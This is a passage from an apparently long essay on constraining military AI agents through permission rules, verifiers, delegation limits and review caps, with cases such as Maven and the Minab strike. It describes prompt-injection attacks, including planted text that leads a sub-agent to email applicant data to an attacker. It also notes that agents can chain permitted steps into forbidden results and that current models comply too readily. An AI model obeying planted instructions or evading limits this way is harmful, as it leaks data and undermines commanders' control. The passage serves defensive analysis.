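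According to Bruun and colleagues, states broadly accept the duty to foresee and limit effects but disagree about how much users must know and how far in advance. Bruun and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of unpredictability. A system may fail to perform as it did in testing, or its user may be unable to foresee what it will do in particular surroundings. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still be unpredictable in the second sense if the officer using it doesn't know what depends on the server it shuts down.

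Writers on cyber operations also focus on effects. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* treats such capabilities as tools that people use, whose legality generally depends on the nature and extent of their effects, including those in other states. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) gives a practical reason for this. Self-spreading tools can move beyond their operators' control, and evidence of what anyone intended at a given moment may not exist, so lawyers turn to effects, causation and foreseeability. On this approach, a commander could not excuse the clinic's lost diesel merely by showing that the agent stayed within its permitted database, because the question would be whether someone should have foreseen the loss.

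Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis of foreseeable effects but do not require a human to perform it, and that autonomous systems may one day perform it as well as people or better. An agent could perhaps trace a server's dependencies faster than a staff officer. But the experts SIPRI gathered in 2022 all held that autonomous weapons can supplement human decisions on force but cannot replace them. Jensen's argument also does not make the analysis any easier, because an agent cannot count a hosting company's customers without seeing its contracts.

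Much of what agents do in networks may not count as an "attack" under international law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not count destroying data as an attack unless physical harm follows. France uses a broader definition that includes disabling a system, even temporarily. Kaminska and colleagues noted in 2021 that no state had formally declared that NotPetya broke international law. To fill this gap, they propose a non-binding norm under which states would design cyber operations to prevent indiscriminate damage and review each design before launch.

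Their proposal fits worms better than agents. They argue that an automated worm's design determines its use, so a review of the code covers both. But an officer can give a language-model agent a new task in one sentence, and an administrator can add a destination to its list in a minute, without changing the model. A review would have to cover the task, the accounts and the destinations together, and would need repeating when any of them changed. Kaminska and colleagues already consider it impractical to repeat a standard legal review every time software changes.

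Some of the law on protecting civilians applies to intelligence work. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Bruun and colleagues list this duty alongside the specific precautions for attacks. Before an agent enters a haulier's dispatch system, even if only to read it, the officer therefore has reason to ask who else receives fuel through that system and what would happen to them if it crashed.

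## Limits on task: permissions, rules and delegation

A munition has only one way of acting on whatever it finds, so a limit on target types is enough. A language-model agent can act in many ways, and the nearest substitute is a list of permitted actions that specifies which objects each action may affect and in what circumstances the agent may take it.

### Least privilege

Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, gives a program or person only the permissions the job requires. A clerk who prints payslips, for instance, can read salaries but not change them. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires software to check every protected operation, not just the first login.

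Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the permissions a task requires depend on how the agent decides to do it. Suppose the fuel agent could estimate the brigade's deliveries to within 15% from satellite photographs, or to within 5% from a haulier's dispatch records. The more accurate plan involves breaking into the haulier's network, and an administrator who grants exactly the permissions that this plan needs has followed least privilege to the letter. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply the principle to the choice of plan as well. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within the permissions G that it already has:

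A(π) ⊆ G

If an error of 15% is acceptable, the photographs are enough and there is no reason to consider the intrusion. But the instruction to map the fuel supply includes no figure for acceptable error, so someone has to decide on one.

### Rules that software checks before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. The software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, it pauses the agent and asks the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination leaves the decision with the model, so it is much closer to a stated limit than the others are.

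Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a robot agent given dangerous household instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Before the robot pours, the software checks that the object is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rules reduced the share of dangerous instructions the robot carried out to zero in all ten hazard categories, from as high as 79% in one of them. Rules for a coding agent caught over 90% of the risky programs it tried to run.

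These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards used in the tests. They also had OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, write rules for the robot from a sample of the hazards, and those rules caught only about 71% of the dangerous cases. A military command is in a similar position, because it knows some of the ways an agent can go wrong and has to guess at the rest.

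Under AgentSpec, an action goes ahead unless a rule catches it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses this default and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use. For example, an agent that summarises email may read the latest 20 messages and send the summary only to its own user. When the software blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so that it can try another way.

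Nobody could write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as results come in. This creates an opening for an attacker, because a sentence planted in an email could persuade the model to loosen the rules. Progent closes the opening with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, the software accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

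A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs explicit approval. The model can therefore tighten the agent's limits by itself but cannot loosen them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent retrieves. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other. In these runs, the software approved every loosening of the rules, so the solver stopped nothing and the improvement came from the rules that the model wrote. When a person reviewed the first draft of the rules and every later expansion, no attack in the first collection succeeded.

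An officer's vague instruction poses a different problem from one planted by an attacker. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is sound, and they acknowledge that an ambiguous request may produce overly broad permissions. If the model drafting the rules takes "find" to include logging in to hauliers' networks, the first set of rules will allow it. The solver will not flag this, because the permissions have not expanded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

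### Keeping retrieved data away from the rules and the plan

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, also have a model write rules for each task, but their system, Conseca, gives that model only the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some trusted context, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. The model writes the rules before the agent starts, with a reason for each, and ordinary software applies them. For answering urgent work emails, the rules let the agent send mail only from the user, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it to delete anything.

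Conseca's rule-writing model is not given the emails themselves, so a sentence planted in one cannot change the rules. In a trial, Tsai and Bagdasarian added an email asking for all emails about urgent security problems to be forwarded to an employee. An agent without rules forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the task was to act on urgent emails.

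Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that, under this restriction, the model cannot foresee actions that depend on material it isn't allowed to see, as when a user says "do what my manager's email asks". Much intelligence work involves actions of this kind. For example, the fuel agent learns where to look from intercepted reports, some of which the enemy may have written.

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to the agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's instruction and the tool descriptions and writes a complete program for the task. A second model reads the retrieved data but has no tools. Its answers go into the program as values that the first model never sees.

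For the fuel task, the program might search an archive, have the second model extract the coordinates of each depot, and put them on the map. An enemy report that includes the words "send this map to the following address" could lead to a wrong coordinate, but it could not add a step that sends anything. The software also tracks where each value came from, so a rule can let the agent email a weather forecast to an ally but not the text of an intercepted message. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this check is needed because software that only isolates an agent has to permit or forbid email as a whole, and if it permits email, an attacker can have the agent send secrets in an ordinary-looking message.

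The program is written before the agent sees any data, so it already contains every step the agent could take. It can include branches, such as looking for railway yards if the depots are empty. An enemy who controls a report can influence which branch the agent takes, but nothing the agent reads can add a new branch. An agent built this way would lose much of the initiative that worries Davidovic, along with much of its ability to follow an unexpected lead.

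### Rules proved in advance and contracts that allow some failures

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write and verify an agent's rules before the agent runs. A model drafts a rule as a short program and lists unclear points in the request for the user to settle. Software then tests the program, and a verifier tries to prove that whenever certain conditions hold before the program runs, certain others will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's counterexample to revise the rule. While the agent runs, the finished program only has to check each action, which takes little time.

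Such a proof shows that the program satisfies its formal conditions, but not that those conditions match what the officer meant. When no user is available to resolve an ambiguity, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation. A language model also supplies the facts that the program checks. If the verified rule is never to put a medical site on the map, the program will always refuse a site marked as medical, but whether the generator tanks in a hospital yard get that mark depends on the language model. Richard and colleagues recommend formal methods of this kind only for the outer limits of a mission, because a goal stated in words is less specific than anything a verifier can prove.

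Bhardwaj (2026) instead uses a behavioural contract that specifies how often the agent must comply. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent satisfies the contract if, over *k* consecutive observations, the share that comply is above *p* and a measure of behavioural drift stays below *δ*. If *p* is 99% and *k* is 1,000, the agent can break the rule nine times and still satisfy the contract. Nine violations may be acceptable for a rule about the layout of a report, but not for a rule against entering a neutral country's networks. A contract is more useful for requirements that no program can check, such as interpreting the word "supporting" as the officer would.

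*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) takes Bhardwaj's framework as given and measures what happens when several agents under such contracts work together, without assuming that their failures are independent. Suppose two sub-agents each misread "supporting" 5% of the time, and one checks the other's work. Both are wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if they run the same model and misread the word in the same cases, so the check catches none of the misreadings.

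### The fuel instruction as eight rules

The officer's instruction was "Find and map the fuel supply network supporting the enemy brigade in the northern sector, and keep the picture current." The table turns it into rules that software could check before each action. The table's figures are invented.

| | When the agent tries to | Software allows it if | Otherwise | Phrase | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
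| 1 | Search a source | The source is one of 14 listed for the sector | Block | "in the northern sector" | Yes |
| 2 | Map a site | Its coordinates are inside the sector | Block | "in the northern sector" | Yes for imagery, less so for text |
| 3 | Map a site | Its type is depot, pipeline, pumping station, tanker park or railhead | Block | "fuel supply network" | Only as far as the model labels it correctly |
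| 4 | Map a site | Two delivery records from the past 30 days link it to the brigade | Ask | "supporting the enemy brigade" | No, the records are a stand-in |
| 5 | Map a site | No protected site on the command's register is within 300 metres | Ask | None | Yes, if the register is complete |
| 6 | Log in to a computer outside the command | An officer has approved that computer | Ask | "Find" | Yes |
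| 7 | Schedule a repeated search | It runs at most hourly and ends within seven days | Block | "keep the picture current" | Yes |
| 8 | Send the map | The recipient is the intelligence section | Block | None | Yes |

Writing the rules forces the officer to choose between readings that the sentence left open. Under rule 2, a refinery outside the sector stays off the map even if it supplies the whole brigade. The officer may not want that, but can see it in advance and change the rule. Rules 5 and 8 cover things that the instruction doesn't mention and that the officer would have taken for granted when speaking to a captain.

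"In the northern sector" can be checked because a list of sources and a set of coordinates capture most of its meaning. "Supporting the enemy brigade" can't be checked this way, so Rule 4 counts delivery records instead. The rule misses a depot that keeps no records and accepts a filling station where two of the brigade's lorries happened to stop. The count also depends on a model to read the reports and decide whether "the 3rd's tankers" belong to this brigade.

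Rule 3 has the same weakness. The software will refuse a site labelled "hospital", but if the agent labels the hospital's generator tanks "depot", it will allow them. Rules 1, 6, 7 and 8 are stronger because the facts they check come from the network, the clock and the mail system, not from the agent's model. A command reviewing a set of rules should therefore ask where the software gets each fact it checks.

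Rules can also lose detail before they reach the system that applies them. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person. The software that issues the agent's credential reduces this to a general permission to send mail, and the mail server then correctly accepts a message to anyone. Rule 8 would fail in this way if the server received only a general permission to send mail. To prevent this, the credentials must allow only effects that the policy permits.

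### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

An agent can obey all eight rules and still do something that the officer would have forbidden. Suppose one of the 14 sources is a company that sells satellite images, and the agent orders 40 images of places along the same road in two days. Each order is within the rules, but anyone who sees the company's order book can now guess where the next attack will come. Checking each order separately cannot reveal this harm because it comes from the orders taken together.

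The same problem arises with the two reallocations that Richard and colleagues imagine, transferring a maintenance unit and reassigning the unit that screens the main attack. A rule could allow the first and block the second by prohibiting any reassignment of a screening unit within six hours of an attack. But the system could first change the unit's listed task from "screening" to "reserve", which may be a permitted edit, and then move it. The maintenance transfer might also be harmful if that unit repairs the screening unit's vehicles.

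Richard and colleagues note that a command can document its units and its data feeds, but not the reallocations that a system might generate by combining them. With 40 units and ten areas, there are 360 ways to move one unit to a different area and 63,180 ways to move two, which is too many to write a rule for each.

A rule about the result is easier to write. The software could apply each proposal to a copy of the plan and require that at least one unit is in position to screen the main force from six hours before the attack until two hours after it starts. This condition catches the direct reassignment. It also catches the relabelling if the software checks units' positions and capabilities rather than their labels.

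Several systems from 2026 check sequences of actions in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes VIGIL, which checks the order of an agent's tool calls and how data moves between them, and Bounded Agents, which keeps a session history so that it can reject prohibited combinations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) sets conditions on the whole series of tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that holds only if the assumption does. In the paper's example, the agent guarantees that refunds stay within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorisation data.

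Checks on results assume that the database is accurate, which matters a great deal in war. If the database still lists a screening unit that the enemy destroyed an hour ago, the software will treat the screening requirement as met and the attack will go ahead unscreened. The checks also cover only the results that somebody thought to rule out. A command that has a rule about screening may have none about what its orders for satellite images reveal.

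### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent that divides its work among sub-agents also has to divide its permissions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) say that when an agent contacts others, they should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has permitted it to do. A logistics database could then refuse a request from a sub-agent that cannot show a chain of permission leading back to an officer.

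Each agent in that chain should pass on only the permissions needed for the part of the task it delegates, so that an attacker who takes over one sub-agent gains little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this privilege attenuation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. In the planning system with sub-agents for supply, strike options and intelligence collection, the supply sub-agent might read stock levels at certain depots but have no access to target files. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues also want access granted only when a task needs it and withdrawn when the task ends.

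Another proposal is to set meta-permissions, which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent that is competent to use a database may still be a poor judge of which other agents should use it. A separate verifier could check each proposed grant before the agent passes on access.

Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions does not by itself limit what the sub-agents do together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises one purchase, and the agent delegates to two sub-agents, allowing each to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. In a military task, the same mistake could send two convoys when the commander approved one. The software has to keep a single count for the whole task and reserve a unit before each action, so that two sub-agents cannot both claim the last one. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies a similar principle,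 under which budgets for resources and time obey conservation laws when agents delegate.

A retry can also exceed the limit. If an order to a depot gets no reply, the depot may still have acted on it, and a second order could duplicate the first. A fixed identifier for each order normally lets the depot's software recognise a repeat. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent that gets no reply may change its plan, for example by splitting the order in two, and the identifiers then no longer match.

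Text passed between agents can also carry an attack, even when each agent is well protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from an orchestrator and two sub-agents, all using CaMeL. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants through a messaging service, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the sub-agent that searched the database both treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to the other sub-agent, which treated the whole request as instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

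Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least one untrusted source has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data, and software rejects any instruction that contains retrieved material. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5, one of the stronger models, resisted every attack even without protection, so the attacks were probably too weak to show how current models would fare against a determined enemy.

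### When an agent must stop and ask

An agent must ask before exceeding its permissions, and software can enforce this without relying on the model. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between choosing within a permission and enlarging the permission. Suppose the officer lets the agent send the map to the liaison officer at division headquarters. The agent can look up the name in a staff directory, because that only identifies the permitted recipient. If an incoming report contains a request to send another copy to a neighbouring brigade, the agent must ask first, however reasonable the request sounds, because the report's author has no authority to add recipients.

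Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent reassign a failed sub-task by itself if the sub-task's effects can be undone. If they can't be undone and the stakes are high, they would require the agent to stop at once or refer the problem to a person.

It is harder to make an agent ask before taking an action that is permitted but may not be what the officer meant. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. Current models have a wide zone because they comply with almost anything that their safety training and standing instructions don't rule out. In a long chain of agents, each passes on a slight misreading as if it were an order. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to query, but an agent that fails to notice the ambiguity will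 not ask.

Software can catch some of these cases indirectly. Rule 5 makes the agent send a query about any site near a hospital on the register, whether or not the model flags a problem. A command could also have the agent draw the map twice, once under a narrow reading of "supporting" and once under a wide one. The agent would then consult the officer about the word's meaning only if the maps differed, for example if one had 40 sites and the other 90.

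An agent is less likely to stop and ask if developers count only finished tasks, because asking then scores no better than failing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts in which referring a matter to someone else, or declining with reasons, also counts as an acceptable outcome. It also allows limits to be kept in a separate document, so that a military command could tighten them without rewriting the task description.

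If an agent asks for approval too often, officers will start approving its requests routinely, the same habit that makes time limits ineffective. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes to the rules were expansions that needed approval. At that rate, an agent whose rules change 200 times a day would make about 12 requests, which an officer could consider properly. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the steps that carry out one decision into a single request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The software must also treat silence as a refusal, or the agent will be free to act without approval whenever the radio link fails.

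### What tight rules cost

Armed forces buy agents partly because the agents can find steps that nobody listed in advance. If every action needs a rule, someone has to list the steps, and an ordinary program might then do the job more cheaply and reliably. The tests give some idea of how much less useful the rules make an agent.

| Rules | Test | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
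|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks for a robot agent | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Progent | Simulated office, banking and travel tasks | – | About the same |
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| A ban on all changes | The same 20 tasks | 14.0 | 0 |
| CaMeL on each agent | Professional tasks shared among sub-agents | – | 21.6 percentage points fewer, on average |

The objection is strongest against the ban on all changes, since all 20 tasks required the agent to write something. Rules fitted to the task reduce performance far less. Some tasks failed under Conseca for trivial reasons. In one case, its rules stopped the agent from creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent could not find another way. CaMeL reduces performance the most because its program has to provide for everything in advance, but the loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models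 tested. Better models may therefore reduce the loss further.

Progent reduced the agent's usefulness so little partly because Shi and colleagues let it use all the harmless read-only tools and relied on the rules to restrict the rest. An agent explores mostly by reading, so a command can preserve much of the agent's usefulness by letting it read freely and strictly limiting what it can change. This works well for the command's own archives but poorly outside them, where reading a haulier's records means breaking into its computer and buying an image tells the seller what the command is interested in.

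None of these tests involved a military task or an opponent trying to hide, and a capable enemy will do things the rules don't cover. Suppose the brigade stops using lorries and starts bringing in fuel by river. Rule 3 has no entry for river landings, so the software leaves them all off the map. The officer sees fewer sites each day and may conclude that the brigade is running out of fuel.

A more permissive rule would have avoided this, but so would a report of what the rule blocked. If the map comes with a note that rule 3 excluded 11 sites, all river landings, the officer can add that category in a minute. The agent can then still find things nobody expected, and a person decides whether they belong in the task.

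## Limits on agents that advise and do not act

Suppose the fuel agent reads only the command's own archive, alters no records and sends its map only to the intelligence section. A firewall, a restricted account and a list of permitted recipients would not block any of this. If an officer believed the map, it could still lead to a strike on a civilian haulier's yard.

Armed forces call such tools decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers data and presents analyses, predictions or recommendations to the people who decide. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) contrasts them with autonomous weapons, whose misidentifications cause harm directly, whereas a misidentification by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on it.

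People can act on such advice very quickly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to intelligence, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men on their way home from an olive press. A third man lost his arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software brought the vehicle to the commander's attention, though it contained no language model and applied no force.

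A command can still limit which questions an agent may answer, what data it may use, how many recommendations it gives each reviewer in an hour, and how people may use its output.

### The questions an agent may answer

An officer could ask the fuel agent how much diesel the brigade received last week, which depots matter most to the brigade, or which depot to strike first. A command might allow the first question and forbid the last.

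The legal duties in an attack fall on people, which is a reason to leave some questions to them. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that software may inform the judgement of whether an attack is lawful, but not that software may replace that judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computer models can displace the qualitative judgement needed to decide whether civilian harm would be excessive. On this view, an agent may count the houses within 300 metres of a depot but may not decide whether destroying them is acceptable.

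The ICRC also wants armed forces to consider whether a task suits such a tool, and to use the tool only for tasks on which they have rigorously tested it. The ICRC would exclude these tools from nuclear command and control.

Some supporters of military AI also prefer narrow tasks. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose software to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition and to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. They compare most of the work to the scheduling that parcel companies already automate. They would give language models small jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that allies may see.

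Software can enforce part of this limit by making the agent fill in a form with fields for, say, a site's location, type, source and date, but none for its priority. Even so, an agent that lists five of 40 sites first has given the officer a ranking. The officer can also get the agent to pick a target, despite the limit, by asking a series of factual questions, such as which depot's loss would stop the brigade soonest, which has the weakest air defences and which has the fewest people nearby at night.

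### The data it may draw on

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, can restrict data according to a user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets but doesn't improve the advice. An agent that only advises does most of its harm by being wrong, which is more likely when its data are old or incomplete.

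A command therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum. It could forbid the agent to propose a site unless the archive holds an image of it from the past 14 days and the agent has checked a register of schools and hospitals. Software can check both conditions. But a report written yesterday may repeat an observation from five years ago, so the rule has to apply to the date of the original observation, and the software must track where each fact came from.

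The ICRC asks developers to show users how current the data are, and to include data on where civilians live and how they move. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilians before attacks, but that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Requiring an agent to consult such a map achieves little unless someone collects the data and keeps the map up to date.

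### The number of recommendations per reviewer and hour

For an agent that advises, scale means the number of recommendations people have to judge. If *N* recommendations arrive in a day and *R* reviewers each work *h* hours, the average time for each item in minutes is

60 × *R* × *h* ÷ *N*

If 20 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations a day, each has 50 to review. On an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has 9.6 minutes per recommendation to open the file, study the images and record a decision. A reviewer who worked for 24 hours without a pause would have 28.8 minutes for each.

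The figure of 20 comes from US Army exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions in one hour. If 20 people made them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Most of the 2,000 people in the earlier cell presumably spent their time finding, copying and forwarding data, so a smaller staff does not necessarily mean less scrutiny. But anyone who handled a file could also have noticed something odd in it.

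A command can instead base the limit on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes 45 minutes, 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can handle about 213 items a day, and software can hold back the rest. The software has to count sites rather than recommendations, because an agent could otherwise put 40 sites into one recommendation.

Reviewers could spend less time on clear cases. If they gave 800 clear cases 3 minutes each, they would still have 36 minutes for each of the other 200. The weakness is that someone or something must first decide which cases are clear. If the agent does the sorting, a school that an old record lists as a barracks may well get only 3 minutes of review. A daily cap raises the same problem, since something has to decide which 213 of the 1,000 candidates people see.

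### What reviewers do with the time

Extra minutes help only if reviewers use them to look for errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

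Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let 2 through. If they followed wrong advice as often as those students did, they would let 13 through. Trained officers may do better, but they would also be under much more pressure.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more likely to over-rely on an agent's advice.

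There is less evidence from staff exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

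In another exercise on 1 July, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack settled on a far less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so people do not always follow a model's advice. Neither the students nor Donovan raised the issue of Taiwan, which the instructor thought essential. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it involves few people and a model that is now old. Their claim that such models cannot by design handle unprecedented situations is also too strong for current ones. However, the deference they saw is a human habit, and a better model would give people more reason to defer.

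They recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting the software. A command could enforce this by hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has studied the same images and recorded a view. The reviewer would have 9.6 minutes in total to form that view, read the agent's case and compare the two.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. The total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts could spend 24 minutes on each item if they received 400 a day, so a cap would matter most on the opening day.

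The calculation is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because the number of reviewers is not public and a count of strikes leaves out recommendations that people rejected. Staffs also usually prepare the targets for an opening day well in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

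On the first day a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that several media reports cite US officials confirming American involvement. The reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault.

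It is therefore well established that the campaign used Maven, but not that Maven helped choose the school as a target. An old record could also have misled a staff working without AI. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a rule on the age of data would have addressed the cause more directly than a longer review, since a reviewer with half an hour and the same old file might also have approved the strike.

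Accounts also differ on what the language model in Maven did. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Anthropic's Claude as putting intelligence reports into plain language for officers. According to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*, Claude analysed the data, recommended targets and suggested what type of force to use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Even if Claude only put reports into plain language, it might have influenced decisions by leaving a doubt out of a summary.

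Better records would settle some of this, because a command cannot measure how often its reviewers catch errors without a record of which recommendations led to which strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about a different strike, a US military spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI.

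By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. A system asked for more targets then would have to propose weaker ones, so a larger share of its recommendations would be wrong. A cap suited to February would be too loose.

### The uses people may make of the output

A command can also restrict how its staff use an agent's work. It might let them use the fuel map to estimate how long the brigade can keep moving, but not to nominate targets. The ICRC proposes a similar rule for decision-support systems, which it says must never produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

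Developers sometimes set such limits too. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its tools phased out within six months, according to Vision of Humanity. A supplier's limit lasts only as long as the customer accepts it or cannot easily switch suppliers.

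Labels help people follow these rules. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI, Newswav reports. But the label can disappear when someone copies a map onto a briefing slide, and nobody can make an officer forget what the map showed. As a firmer check at the point of use, the software that handles strike requests could refuse any request that does not cite at least one source the agent neither found nor summarised.

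### Whether a human decision at the end is enough

Many officials think only the decision to strike needs a human. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. A person who can reject any recommendation remains legally responsible for accepting one. Commanders have always relied on staff work they could not redo themselves, and those staffs made terrible mistakes without modern AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Software that finds a school on an old map might prevent some of these errors.

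Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, take the opposite position for Article 36. On 27 March they called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They want these rules to keep such systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data fed into them, and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. A coalition of civil society groups went further in June and asked states to stop using AI anywhere in the kill chain, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

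The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision support may reduce civilian harm, for example by alerting forces to civilians nearby, and it does not ask for a halt to its use. But it warns that someone who attacks based on the output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". It wants interfaces that do not overwhelm users and that let them challenge a recommendation, and it wants systems tested again whenever their intended use changes.

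In response to claims that military AI is beneficial, Guyot and Moyes argue that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after it was introduced. This finding weakens some optimistic claims, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rise, which could have come from changes in the campaign.

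The case for relying on a person's final decision is strong only if that person could realistically have decided otherwise. That takes time, some information that did not come through the agent, and a habit of looking for errors. Without independent information, the person is like the prosecutor in Davidovic's comparison, who sees only the evidence a police officer selected. In the post, Cooper also praised tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds, but somebody might have noticed a mistake in that time.

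"Primary basis" needs a clearer test, however. An officer who spends nine minutes confirming a site with images the agent selected could sincerely deny that the agent was the primary basis for the strike. One possible test is whether the officer could still justify the strike if everything from the agent were removed from the file. A halt is easier to enforce than this test, but it would also stop recommendations that people check properly.

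### Limits in intelligence law

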